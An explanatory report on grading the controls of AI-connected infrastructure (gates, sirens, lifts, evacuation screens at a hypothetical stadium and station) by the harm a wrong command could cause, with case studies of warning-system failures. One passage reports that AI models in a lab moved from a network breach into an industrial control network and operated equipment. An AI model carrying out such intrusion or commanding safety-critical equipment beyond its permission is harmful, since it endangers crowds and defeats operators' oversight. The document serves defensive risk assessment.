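# Classifying controls in AI-connected physical infrastructure as informational, operational or safety-critical

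## Sensors, controls and the three tiers

Large buildings, sports venues, factories and railways depend on computers that measure physical conditions and respond by opening vents, locking gates, stopping trains or sounding sirens. Engineers call these computers and the networks that join them operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) that handles email and payroll. Owners are now connecting AI systems to OT. Some of these systems only read the sensors, and others could operate the equipment if given permission. How much permission makes sense depends on the harm a mistake could cause, which ranges from annoyance at a wrong queue time on a screen to deaths when a gate stays locked in front of a frightened crowd. Classifying controls means sorting them by the harm they can do before deciding which ones an AI system may access.

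A control here is any command point through which a person or a program changes something physical or tells people what to do, so it can be a motor switch or the means of making an evacuation announcement. In a hypothetical example, a stadium's crowd arrives and leaves through an adjoining railway station, and a gated concourse connects the two. A shared control room operates the gates, turnstiles, ventilation, screens, loudspeakers and sirens, while the railway signals its trains from elsewhere. The owners want to connect an AI system to as much of this as is sensible.

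### From sensor to actuator

The basic mechanism is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses an algorithm to compute a command from the measurement and a target value, called the setpoint. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, carries out the command. This changes the next measurement, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

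In the stadium's hospitality lounge, the setpoint might be 21°C. The sensor reads 24°C, the controller signals for more cool air, and a motor turns a damper in the duct. As the room cools, the controller gradually moves the damper back. Staff watch this on a screen, called a human-machine interface, where they can also change the setpoint. The damper motor is live, meaning that a command to it would take effect at once. If a technician disconnects the motor for testing, commands to it have no effect.

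In some systems, a person acts on the sensor's signal. A sensor that detects a forced door may only raise an alarm in the control room, and a guard then goes to look. NIST still counts such a monitoring system as OT, because its purpose is to get somebody to deal with the event. Railways combine manual and automatic control. A control centre polls each section of line for the state of trains and signals, passes on operators' commands, and issues some commands automatically, for instance to stop a train before it enters a flooded section.

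Some sites also have safety systems with their own sensors, logic and actuators. These systems bring equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that engineers often keep them independent of the ordinary controls so that they still work if those controls fail.

An AI system can attach to the lounge's loop at four points. It can read a copy of the temperature data and predict that a fan will soon fail. It can advise the duty engineer, who can ignore the advice, to cool the room before the doors open. It can write a new setpoint into the controller, which still compares the temperature with that setpoint and enforces any limits its programmer built in. It can also command the damper directly, in which case those limits may no longer apply.

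The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US bodies and agencies from six other countries. The document divides AI more coarsely, into passive and active systems. Staff can apply their existing checks for changes to a passive system's recommendations. An active system influences control directly, so a problem can escalate before operators know about it. A system that only reads or advises is passive, and one that changes setpoints or issues commands is active.

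The line between the informational and operational tiers is not always clear in practice. NIST's examples of possible OT incidents include inaccurate information that leads operators to take the wrong action. An engineer who accepts every AI recommendation without reading it has more or less given the AI control of the setpoint.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

OT includes more than factory equipment. NIST's examples include building automation, transport systems and physical access control, so the stadium's turnstiles and the station's ventilation both count. OT components typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, so a new AI system may have to work with controllers designed long before it existed. Those controllers may also be hard to take offline, because restarting a stuck machine, the usual fix in office IT, may be unacceptable when the machine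 is running a physical process.

The Purdue model, commonly used to describe these systems, arranges computers in levels, from the devices that interact with the physical process up to the business network. The joint guidance lists established and potential AI uses at each level. They are shortened below, with added examples from the stadium and station.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance | At the stadium and station |
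|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations | Smoke detector, gate lock, damper motor |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Lightweight predictive models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state | Controller for one bank of gates |
| 2: local supervisory | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators | Ventilation screen |
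| 3: site-wide supervisory | Monitoring and data stores for all or part of a site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Shared control room |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Improving workflows, including with language models and agents; analysing OT and IT data together | Ticket sales, staff rosters |

Nearly everything in the third column is reading or advising. The exception is level 1, where a small model inside a controller may balance loads or help hold a safe state. AI close to the equipment is therefore not a new idea, but this AI is a narrow, pre-trained model that does one job.

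Three kinds of AI system are relevant here. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate or classify something, such as whether a fan is likely to fail this month. A large language model responds to requests in ordinary language, usually with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent uses models like these to choose and carry out actions towards a goal.

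ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, distinguishes agents from earlier chat systems because agents execute actions over time, while the older systems only gave advice or other outputs. CISA and its partners say in their joint guidance that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the OT network. They also advise against letting language models make OT safety decisions. An agent with the right permissions could act across these levels, turning a request typed in an office into a command to a motor.

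A Purdue level gives only a device's place in the network. The lounge damper and the lock on an emergency exit are both at level 0, but a mistake with the lock is far worse, so grading harm requires a second scale.

### The three tiers

The informational tier holds controls whose wrong output misleads or inconveniences people but cannot by itself lead to injury. For example, if the screen that shows queue times at the stadium's food stalls is wrong, some people stand in a longer queue.

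Controls in the operational tier change equipment or service, but other protections keep an error from injuring anyone. The lounge's temperature setpoint is operational if those protections exist. If an AI system sets it to 40°C, a separate thermal cut-out stops the heater, the guests complain, and an engineer restores the setpoint.

The safety-critical tier covers controls that can injure or kill people, by acting wrongly or failing to act, before another protection takes effect. The lock on the exit gates between the concourse and the station is a clear example. If it stays shut while a crowd presses against the gates, people may die before a steward arrives with a key.

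A control's classification depends heavily on the words "by itself" and "before another protection steps in", and applying them to a real control requires a careful site inspection. The type of device is a poor guide to its tier. A loudspeaker moves nothing, and a message about parking is harmless, but an evacuation message that sends people towards the fire is as dangerous as a locked gate.

These tiers condense several older grading schemes, none of which uses exactly the same three names. The nearest match comes from shipping. IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), a set of requirements from the international association of the societies that certify ships, sorts onboard systems by what happens if they fail:

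- Category I systems cannot cause a dangerous situation by failing. They typically do monitoring, informational and administrative work, and the examples include closed-circuit television and entertainment.
- Failure of a category II system "could eventually lead" to danger. These systems keep the vessel in its normal operating and habitable condition, and fuel oil treatment is one example.
- Failure of a category III system could lead to danger immediately. Propulsion and steering control are here, along with the vessel's safety functions.

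The two schemes are closely similar, but their middle grades differ. IACS separates category II from category III by how quickly a fault becomes dangerous, while the operational tier depends on whether something else would prevent the injury. A fault that builds up slowly and that no other safeguard would catch therefore falls in IACS's category II but is safety-critical in the three-tier scheme. The three-tier test seems better for a venue, because a slow build-up helps only if somebody notices the fault in time.

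APTA, the US public transport association, divides rail transit systems into five zones in *Defining a Security Zone Architecture for Rail Transit and Protecting Critical Zones* (2012). The highest is the safety-critical zone, which contains signalling and interlocking (the logic that prevents conflicting train movements). It is followed by a fire and life-safety zone, an operationally critical zone, an enterprise zone and an external zone for outside connections. APTA's *Securing Control and Communications Systems in Rail Transit Environments* assigns traction power and supervisory systems that are not critical to life safety to the operationally critical zone. Both documents are about protection from cyberattack, so the zones rank what to defend. A three-tier scheme merges some of them, so signalling and fire detection would both be safety-critical at the station.

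APTA also puts turnstiles in the enterprise zone, along with accounting, which is reasonable for machines that collect fares. But at the stadium, a turnstile that won't turn can also block a crowd, so copying APTA's grade would overlook that risk. IACS guards against this mistake by treating its examples as guidance only and requiring an evaluation for each vessel.

Two other schemes differ from the three tiers in scope. NIST's sample table of high, moderate and low impact rates an on-site death as high, a major injury as moderate, and an injury needing first aid as low. It also rates the loss of more than a quarter of revenue as high, so a ticketing failure on the day of a cup final might be rated high even if nobody was hurt. The three tiers consider only injury, and they are stricter at the bottom, since a control that could cause even a first-aid injury by itself is not informational.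 ONR, the British nuclear regulator, uses categories A to C for safety functions and corresponding classes 1 to 3 for systems. The food-stall screen falls outside that scheme because it covers only what matters to safety.

### Safety, security and capability

The three tiers grade safety rather than security. In the joint guidance, safety concerns physical harm from equipment that OT controls. Security is the protection of information and systems from people who should not read, alter or disable them.

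Security and safety can conflict on a single gate. A security manager wants the concourse gates locked against people without tickets, while a safety manager wants them open as soon as people need to get out. NIST gives safety priority: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The two concerns also overlap, because an intruder who reaches the gate lock can cause the injury that the safety manager fears.

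In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to the equipment it affects. Lee runs an operational technology (OT) security company, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But there is independent reason to take intrusion seriously. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory run by the contractor Booz Allen got from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and moved physical equipment.

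Results like that concern what AI systems can do, whereas a control's tier describes the harm a command could cause, regardless of who or what gives it. A simple timer wired to the exit gates operates a safety-critical control, while even the most capable model operates an informational one if it can only update the food-stall screen. Replacing the timer with a better system may make a wrong command less likely, but the gate can still crush people if the command is wrong. Its tier changes only if somebody changes the gate or the protections around it.

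## Listing the controls and the ways each can fail

The owners of a site need a list of its controls before they can assign any of them to a tier. The asset register that many sites keep for maintenance and insurance is a reasonable place to start. But it lists devices, and a single device can do several jobs with very different risks.

### Functions, not devices

The exit gates between the stadium concourse and the station might have a single entry in the register, but they have two functions. They must keep out people without tickets, which concerns the security manager, and let everyone out in a fire, which concerns the safety manager. A single entry forces one grade onto both functions, and whoever fills it in will probably be thinking of ticket control, because the gates do that every day.

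A locked turnstile can control access as intended and still trap people during a fire. The journal article *Popplewell Enquiry* (1985) reports that on 11 May 1985 a fire swept through a crowded timber stand at Bradford City's football ground and killed 56 people. The FBU, the British firefighters' union, says that many fans who tried to escape through the turnstiles died or were seriously injured because the turnstiles were locked.

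A function that needs several devices should still be one entry. Smoke extraction, for example, takes detectors, dampers, fans and a heavy power supply, and people in the concourse are safe only if all of them work together. A difference in scale can also make two commands separate functions. Opening one gate for a wheelchair user and opening every gate at once may use the same motors and screen, but they need separate entries because the second command can do much more harm.

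Each entry then records who or what can command the function, what the function depends on, and what state it goes to when the power fails.

The list of commanders should include everyone and everything that can give the command, whether or not anyone intended them to. In Hawaii, both the state and the counties can sound the public warning sirens (Kerber and Alkonis, 2024, *Lahaina Fire Incident Analysis Report*). At the stadium, the exit gates might respond to the control room, the fire alarm panel, a key switch beside the gate, a timer somebody set up years ago and a contractor's laptop. An AI system belongs on this list once it has a login that can write to the gate controller, even if its owners intend it only to read data.

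Dependencies include power, networks, sensors, other companies' software and people's knowledge. A siren, for example, does little for a crowd that doesn't know what it means. The most reliable way to fill in the power-loss column is to cut the supply while the site is empty and watch what happens. Drawings are less reliable because they go out of date, and a previous contractor may have fitted a different lock from the one on the plan.

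Here is the inventory for the hypothetical stadium and station. The entries describe one plausible installation, and another site could have quite different ones.

| Function | Who or what can command it | What it depends on | When mains power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information screens: show queues and train times | Control-room staff; scheduling software | Network; railway data feed | Go blank |
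| Phone messages: tell ticket holders about delays and routes | Duty manager; ticketing software | Mobile networks; correct recipient list | No new messages; queued ones may arrive late |
| Crowd-density display: shows staff how full each area is | Counting software | Cameras; network | Goes blank, or freezes if only the cameras lose power |
| Turnstile direction: sets each turnstile to entry or exit | Control-room staff; match timetable | Local controllers | Turnstiles turn freely outwards |
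| Ventilation setpoints: set room temperatures | Engineers; building software | Temperature sensors; controllers | Fans stop |
| Lighting: lights stairs and concourse | Staff; timer; daylight sensor | Lighting circuits | Battery emergency lights come on |
| Lift dispatch: sends lifts to floors | Lift controller; firefighters' switch | Motors; door sensors | Lifts stop, perhaps between floors |
| Exit-gate release: lets everyone out | Control room; fire panel; switch at the gate | Latches; wiring | Gates unlock |
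| Siren: warns of danger | Control room; fire panel | Amplifiers; public understanding | Works until its battery runs down |
| Spoken evacuation message: tells people where to go | Announcer; fire panel | Loudspeaker zones; correct recording | Works until its battery runs down |
| Substation door lock: keeps people away from high-voltage equipment | Card reader; key | Card system; lock | Door stays locked from outside |
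| Smoke-extraction fans: clear smoke from escape routes | Fire panel; firefighters' switch | Detectors; dampers; power | Stop until a generator starts |

Some problems appear only when the rows are compared. The fire panel can command the gates, siren, spoken message and fans, so a fault in that panel could disable all four during the same fire. Some of the power-loss states are also worse than they look. A frozen crowd-density display may show a comfortable concourse for several minutes after the crowd has become dangerous, whereas staff can see that a blank display is out of order.

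### Four questions for each control

Once the functions are listed, the next step is to work out how each one could fail. A control can act when it should not, which engineers call a spurious action, or not act when it is needed, which they call a failure on demand. It can also act too late or in the wrong place. These four types cover most failures, and their consequences can differ greatly for the same control. Smoke fans that start when there is no fire waste electricity, but if they start during a fire with the wrong dampers open, they may pull smoke over the people trying to leave.

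| Control | Acts when it should not | Does not act when needed | Acts late | Acts in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information screens | Announce a false cancellation | Blank during a delay | Platform change appears after the train leaves | North exit's directions appear at the south exit |
| Phone messages | Tell fans to leave mid-match | Fans walk to a closed station | Arrive after fans set off | Reach the wrong stand |
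| Crowd-density display | Shows a crush that isn't there | Misses a real crush | Shows the crowd of five minutes ago | Swaps two stairways |
| Turnstile direction | Switches to entry as people leave | Stays on entry at full time | Queue builds before the switch | Sends people to a closed side |
| Ventilation setpoints | Overheat the lounge | Lounge stays stuffy | Lounge cools after the guests leave | Cool an empty room |
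| Lighting | Goes off over a full stairway | Stairs stay dark at dusk | First arrivals climb in the dark | Lights an empty stand |
| Lift dispatch | Takes a lift away from firefighters | Leaves a wheelchair user stranded | Lift comes after the smoke | Doors open on the burning floor |
| Exit-gate release | Lets a crowd onto a full platform | Crowd presses against shut gates | Crush begins before gates open | Opens a route towards the fire |
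| Siren | Crowd rushes the exits | People stay in their seats | Less time to escape | Empties a safe stand |
| Spoken evacuation message | Sends people out for no reason | People don't know which way to go | Recommends a route that is now blocked | Gives one stand another stand's route |
| Substation door lock | Unlocks beside live equipment | Keeps a rescuer out | Relocks long after the technician leaves | Opens a different substation |
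| Smoke-extraction fans | Waste power and chill the hall | Smoke fills the concourse | Smoke reaches head height first | Pull smoke towards people |

A careful team would write more than one answer in most of these boxes. For instance, the lock takes two commands, lock and unlock, and all four questions apply to each.

### Sirens and alerts

Public warning systems have failed in all four ways, and official inquiries have traced several of the causes.

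At 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 outdoor sirens in Dallas went off with no emergency. Officials blamed a hacker in the Dallas area, according to City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017). My9NJ's *Radio signals used to set off Dallas tornado sirens* reported that the intruder used radio signals, so apparently an outsider with a transmitter could command the sirens. Frightened residents phoned the emergency number, which received about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., twice what the city usually gets in the whole night, according to Associated Press' *Not so silent night* (2017). About 800 calls came within 15 minutes, and the longest wait reached six minutes. By delaying calls about real emergencies, a false alarm can endanger people who never heard it.

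Staff could not silence the sirens until 1:17 a.m., and only by deactivating the whole system. Engineers shut down its radio equipment and repeaters, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and the city expected to have no sirens until late on Sunday. Stopping the spurious action therefore meant that the sirens would have failed on demand until they were restored. In the meantime, the city relied on local media, emergency calls and a federal radio alert system.

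On 13 January 2018 an authorised employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert telling people throughout the islands to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) reported the findings of Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators to the US Senate. A supervisor had started a drill with a recording that contained the word "exercise" three times, but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee at the console believed the threat was real. The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood which shift would run the drill and was not in the room.

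The agency's procedures allowed one mistaken person to send a live missile alert, and no later step could stop it. Phone carriers passed it on within seconds. The system gives carriers no discretion to question an alert, which is sensible for real threats. The agency later began requiring two people to approve each alert, but two-person approval has its own problems.

Sensors can also trigger false alarms. After a false earthquake alert on 4 December 2025, members of Congress asked the US Geological Survey why multiple seismic stations had reported shaking that did not happen, and what checks the agency makes on readings before it alerts the public, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). The number of stations matters for an inventory because designers often treat agreement between sensors as confirmation, which is weak if the sensors share a fault.

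How long a spurious action lasts depends on whether anybody has planned how to stop it. In Hawaii, the agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the first official correction, on social media, at 13 minutes after the alert, and the correction through the alert system at 38 minutes. ARIA, the French government's record of industrial accidents, describes a smaller case at a battery factory, where a guard put out a fire with an extinguisher. Staff silenced the siren at 3:08 a.m. and reset it at 4:29, but a fault then set it off again. It stopped at 5:00, when somebody disconnected its relay. An inventory should record how to stop each control and who can do it at night.

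#### The sirens nobody sounded

The fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, on 8 August 2023 killed 102 people. The public sirens stayed silent. Kerber and Alkonis, whom the state's attorney general commissioned to investigate, found several reasons, any one of which might have been enough:

- Emergency managers said that they did not discuss sounding the sirens that day. Officials had never used them for a wildfire.
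- Of the five sirens in the area, test records listed three as out of order. Across the state about a fifth are broken on any given day.
- The other two needed a mobile phone signal to receive the command, and mobile service was failing. The investigators think both were very likely unreachable.

Even the two sirens described as working may be faulty. The test reports list only broken sirens, so a siren counts as working if nobody has reported a fault. The stadium's owners could easily make the same assumption about a smoke fan that last ran two years ago.

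People might also have misunderstood the sirens, which Hawaii has traditionally used for tsunamis. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Maui's emergency chief defended his decision not to sound them partly by saying that the public learns to seek higher ground when a siren goes off. A siren has no words, so it can only signal an instruction people have already learned. Kerber and Alkonis doubt that residents and visitors would have known what to do, although they think the noise might have prompted some to look for more information. They call the effectiveness of sirens an open question, so Lahaina does not prove that working sirens would have saved the town. It is good evidence that a control can be unavailable for several unrelated reasons at once, and that a test of the siren alone would have found only some of them.

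The false missile alert also played some part in this. Kerber and Alkonis write that, five years on, it had made officials hesitant to use the sirens for other emergencies. Within weeks of the missile alert, Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, had warned Congress that false alarms damage the credibility of later warnings. So the four failures are not independent. Every false evacuation message at the stadium makes the next true one less likely to work, because the crowd may ignore it or the duty manager may wait for more proof.

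#### Late, and in the wrong place

A warning can arrive late even when every machine in the chain is quick. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, evacuation orders for some neighbourhoods of Altadena came long after houses there had burned down, according to an Associated Press analysis in WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found unclear and contradictory policies on who could order an evacuation, and an emergency office whose 37 full-time staff were too few for the area it covered, but no single point of failure.

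Field staff recall suggesting a much wider evacuation shortly before midnight, but the commanders do not recall this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the review, adds text messages from that half-hour, which mention only two zones, both already under orders. An inventory that times the siren from button press to sound would miss this kind of delay, so the timing should start when somebody first has reason to act.

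Two days into the same emergency, at 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, Los Angeles County issued an evacuation message for the Kenneth Fire, which threatened communities around Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills. The message mistakenly went to nearly 10 million county residents, according to the county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), published the same day.

To target an alert, the county's software sends the text and a polygon marking the area to the federal gateway for public alerts, which Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2025) describes. Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) says that in this case the polygon never reached the gateway's phone-alert channel, so the alert went to the whole county. It adds that the software did not tell staff the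 polygon was missing. Genasys, the company that makes the software, blames a network disruption. That cause is less certain, because Los Angeles County (2025) told Garcia in a letter that Genasys could not reproduce the error.

County staff cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds, much faster than Hawaii did, and sent a correction 20 minutes later. Genasys has since added a prompt to notify the user when an alert is about to go county-wide. This is a better safeguard than blocking any alert without a polygon, which might result in no warning at all instead of one sent to the wrong area.

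The wording made the error worse because the original message was vague about location, so people far from the fire could not easily tell that it was not for them. Some phones also kept receiving old alerts for days. The county at first passed on an explanation that phone masts were coming back online after power cuts, but Garcia's later report attributed the problem to network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. At the stadium, a phone message that names the stand and the time would do less damage if it reached the wrong people or arrived an hour late.

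### Locks when the power fails

Doors deserve separate treatment because some locks release when they lose power, which engineers call fail-safe, and others stay locked, which they call fail-secure. An electromagnetic lock is fail-safe because it uses current to hold the door shut. Fail-secure locks need current to release the latch.

The term "fail-safe" is slightly misleading, because it means safe for somebody trying to get out. A fail-safe lock would be the dangerous choice on the substation door, since a power cut could leave the room open to anyone while some of the equipment inside was still live from another supply. A door meant to keep people out should stay shut when everything else has failed, whereas an escape door should open.

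The inventory also needs more than one column for "When the power fails". If a magnetic lock has a battery backup, it will hold through a mains failure and release only when the battery runs down, perhaps hours later. The controller may also lose its network connection while the lock still has power, and the lock may then stay as it was. Some electric latches will not release while somebody is pushing on the door, as a frightened crowd does. The inventory should record each of these conditions separately for the exit gates.

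One door can often meet both needs, because they apply to opposite sides of it. The substation door can have a fail-secure lock on the corridor side and a plain mechanical handle on the inside. During a power cut, passers-by can't get in, but a technician can still leave.

The gates around Lahaina were a harder case because the people outside them were the ones who needed to get through. Kerber and Alkonis report that police and residents had to break open three locked gates along one escape route during the fire, including one on a county water department lot. Keeping the public out of such a lot is reasonable on almost any other day. A list of electronic controls would leave out a padlock because it doesn't respond to a power cut or a fire alarm, but it can block the route that every other control is directing people towards.

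The conflict is clearest in prisons, because the person a cell door must keep in is also the person who must get out in a fire. A control that opens many cells at once is useful in an emergency but dangerous at any other time. One night in June 2013, all the cell doors in a maximum-security wing of a Miami-Dade jail opened together. According to an Associated Press report, there were 48 doors, and they were open for less than five minutes. Four inmates attacked a fifth, who jumped from an upper tier to escape and was hurt in the fall. CBS News' *Security Breach At Dade Jail Blamed On "Human Error"* reports that this was the second such release in under a month.

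The cause was still unclear when those reports appeared. TechWell's *Computer Glitch Blamed for Opening Prison Cell Doors* (2013) reports that the computer log recorded an "operator error", but the jail's director said that the software could record no other kind of error and that nobody knew what triggered it. Investigators were also considering whether guards had taken part. A log that cannot distinguish a guard's command from a software fault is of little use after an incident, and it would be even less useful if an AI system could also issue commands.

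The stadium's exit gates have a milder version of the prison's problem. If they unlock in a power cut, the crowd can leave, but it can also pour onto a full platform beside moving trains. Unlocking still seems the better default, because locked gates would trap people whom stewards could otherwise slow down as they left. But it is only safe if the railway's signaller learns at once that the gates have opened, so the entry for exit-gate release should list that warning, and whatever carries it, as dependencies.

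## Assigning each control to a tier

Once a team has listed the functions and their failures, it can start grading them by their potential to cause injury. Two competent people can easily grade the same gate differently unless they ask the same questions in the same order.

### The procedure

Several of the questions below come from methods that safety engineers use for industrial equipment. A risk graph, a branching chart popular in Europe, is based on the consequence of an event, how often people are in the danger zone and whether they could avoid the harm, according to *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels*. Aalto University's guide to IEC 62061, a machinery safety standard, uses much the same factors in its scoring. Engineers also use both methods to determine how reliable a protection must be, which requires more data than sorting controls into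 three tiers.

The steps apply to one function at a time.

1. Write down the worst credible harm for each failure mode. "Credible" covers anything that could happen with the existing equipment at the busiest or most awkward moment when the site uses the function. It need not have happened before.
2. Count the people in harm's way at that moment.
3. Decide whether they could avoid the harm. They would have to notice the danger, understand it and have somewhere to go.
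4. Estimate how quickly the harm develops, and compare that with the time staff need to notice it and intervene.
5. Decide whether anyone could undo the harm. Reversing the command is not enough.
6. Look for an independent protection that would prevent the injury. It must respond to this particular failure, in time, and must not share a power supply, sensor, program or operator with the control. Somebody must have tested it.
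7. Give each failure mode a tier. If it could not injure anyone, it is informational when the control only tells people something and operational when the control changes equipment or service. If it could injure someone but a protection passes step 6, it is operational. Anything else is safety-critical.
8. Give the function the highest tier that any of its failure modes received.

Steps 2 to 5 affect the tier but do not produce a score. The substation lock is dangerous even if only one person is near the high-voltage equipment, so a small number in step 2 never lowers the tier. A large number can raise it, because crowd pressure can injure people in a situation that would only delay a lone passenger. Steps 3 and 4 help determine what counts as a protection in step 6. For example, a steward who needs two minutes to reach a gate does not count as a protection against a crush that forms in one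 minute.

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, treats time similarly in its safety guide on classifying power-plant equipment. Equipment that a plant does not need until some time after an accident begins may go into a lower class, but only if the plant's owners can show that it is reliable, for example by demonstrating that they could repair it or use something else in the time available.

Step 5 needs care because people who assess software often use "reversible" in a narrower sense. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for AI agents' actions, counts an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the previous state, such as discarding a draft. By that test, locking an exit gate is reversible, since somebody can unlock it a minute later. The right test for a gate is the one in *AURA-Eval* (2026), another framework for judging agents'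 actions, which adds the question of whether anyone can take back the real-world consequences.

Step 8 rules out averaging because a low risk on one dimension doesn't offset a high risk on another. A locked exit gate, for example, is no safer for holding no personal data. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI agents that control physical equipment, including surgical robots and industrial machinery. These agents get a 3 for autonomy, authority to act, reversibility and the reach of a failure, but their average across all the risk dimensions is only 1.92. The framework still rates them as high risk, which seems right, but a reader who saw only the average might think they were medium risk.

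### Rules for ties and doubt

When the team is unsure which of two tiers a control belongs in, it chooses the higher one. For example, if nobody knows whether stewards could open a side gate against a crowd, the team doesn't count that gate as a protection. It also records the question so that a test can settle it. Without that record, unresolved doubts would accumulate and controls would stay in the higher tier.

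A shared command path takes the tier of its most dangerous function. The IAEA applies the same rule to equipment that performs several functions. Suppose one network gateway at the stadium carries both the lounge's temperature setpoints and the exit-gate commands. The gateway is then safety-critical, and so is any login that can write to it, even one created for a thermostat contractor. Separating the two functions avoids this. Where equipment of different classes must connect, the IAEA recommends placing a device such as an optical isolator between them, so that a fault in the lower-class equipment cannot affect the higher-class equipment. The isolator belongs to the higher class.

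A command that disables a protection belongs in the tier the control would have without that protection. The lounge setpoint is operational because a thermal cut-out stops the heater, so a command that bypasses the cut-out is safety-critical. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) applies the same logic to car chargers. It lets only humans switch high voltage or override thermal protection, however confident the AI agent is.

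The most contentious rule is that a low likelihood of death does not lower a control's tier unless a protection layer is proven. The IAEA allows less stringent design rules for functions that deal with the aftermath of a severe accident than for those that deal with more common accidents, because severe accidents are rarer. But nuclear operators have a list of the events that could start an accident and an analysis of how often each occurs, while a stadium usually has only the duty manager's recollection that nothing similar has happened before.

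Likelihood is even harder to estimate when an AI system gives the commands. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that engineers cannot quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they do for control equipment, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A tested mechanical stop doesn't depend on that estimate, because it works the same way however often a wrong command comes.

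### The twelve controls

The table applies the procedure to the hypothetical site. Some of the reasons depend on assumptions that a real team would have to check, such as where stewards stand on match days.

| Control | Tier | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information screens | Queue times: informational. Train times: operational. Exit directions: safety-critical | A wrong queue time costs minutes. A late platform change can start a rush, but platform staff can hold people back. A wrong exit arrow can send people into smoke | Train times go up if nobody controls the platform entrance |
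| Phone messages | Operational | A wrong route could take fans to a closed station, but stewards on the way turn them back | Up, if the site uses them to direct an evacuation |
| Crowd-density display | Operational | It can miss a crush, but stewards on every stairway watch the crowd and can stop people entering | Up, if cameras replace the stewards |
| Turnstile direction | Safety-critical | A crowd can press against turnstiles before anyone opens another way out | Possibly down, with a redesign and proven entry protection |
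| Ventilation setpoints | Operational | A separate thermal cut-out stops the heater | Up, if somebody removes the cut-out |
| Lighting | Safety-critical on stairs | People can fall on a dark stairway, and the emergency lights may not respond to a mistaken "off" command | Down, if some stair lights stay on whatever the software does |
| Lift dispatch | Safety-critical | Until firefighters take over, nothing stops a lift from opening at a burning floor | Down, if the fire panel automatically and reliably recalls the lifts |
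| Exit-gate release | Safety-critical | Shut gates can crush a crowd, and open gates can overfill a platform beside moving trains | No likely change |
| Siren | Safety-critical | Silence can leave people in their seats, and the spoken message depends on the same fire panel | No likely change |
| Spoken evacuation message | Safety-critical | A wrong route can lead people to the fire, and they have little reason to doubt it | No likely change |
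| Substation door lock | Safety-critical | An open door exposes a passer-by to live equipment | Down, if a second locked barrier protects the equipment |
| Smoke-extraction fans | Safety-critical | Smoke can fill the escape route, or the fans can pull it towards people | No likely change |

Eight of the twelve entries are safety-critical, and so is one function of the screens. The share is high because this short list overrepresents emergency equipment. A full inventory would add many thermostats, advertising screens and door counters, most of them in the lower tiers.

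Many battery-powered emergency lights come on only when their circuit loses power. If software switches off the stadium's main lights while the circuit is still live, the stairs may stay dark. A team in a hurry could easily misclassify the lighting control, because it would count the battery lights as the protection.

### A screen that directs an evacuation

The concourse screens are normally the most harmless controls on the site, but in a fire they might show an arrow and the words "Leave by the north exit". The worst credible harm would come from an arrow that points towards the fire, or one that stays up after smoke has blocked the route. Thousands of people might follow it. Those at the back cannot see why the people in front have stopped, so they keep walking and the pressure on those ahead builds. The control room can correct the arrow in a second, but turning the crowd round takes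 much longer.

Screens can cause crowd surges even without an emergency. At London's Euston station, passengers often surged forward when the boards showed their platform, according to ITV News' *'Unacceptable' overcrowding at Euston station is 'putting people at risk'* (2023). ORR, the British rail regulator, analysed video of three incidents there in summer 2023. It found reports of minor injuries and the potential for more serious ones, and required the station's manager, Network Rail, to improve its crowd control. Almost a year later, the passenger group London TravelWatch wrote that last-minute announcements were still making people rush, and that newly installed screens had done little to help during disruption.

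A crush at New Delhi station killed at least 18 people on 15 February 2025, but its cause is disputed. Firstpost reports that an inquiry by the Railway Protection Force, which put the deaths at 20, blamed two announcements close together that gave different platforms for the same train. The Week's *Probe found person with big headload fell on others led to stampede* (2025) reports that the railway minister later told parliament that a high-level committee had traced the crush to a large load falling from a passenger's head. New Delhi therefore does not prove that a wrong announcement can kill, but Step 1 requires only that the harm be credible, and the surges at Euston are enough to show that.

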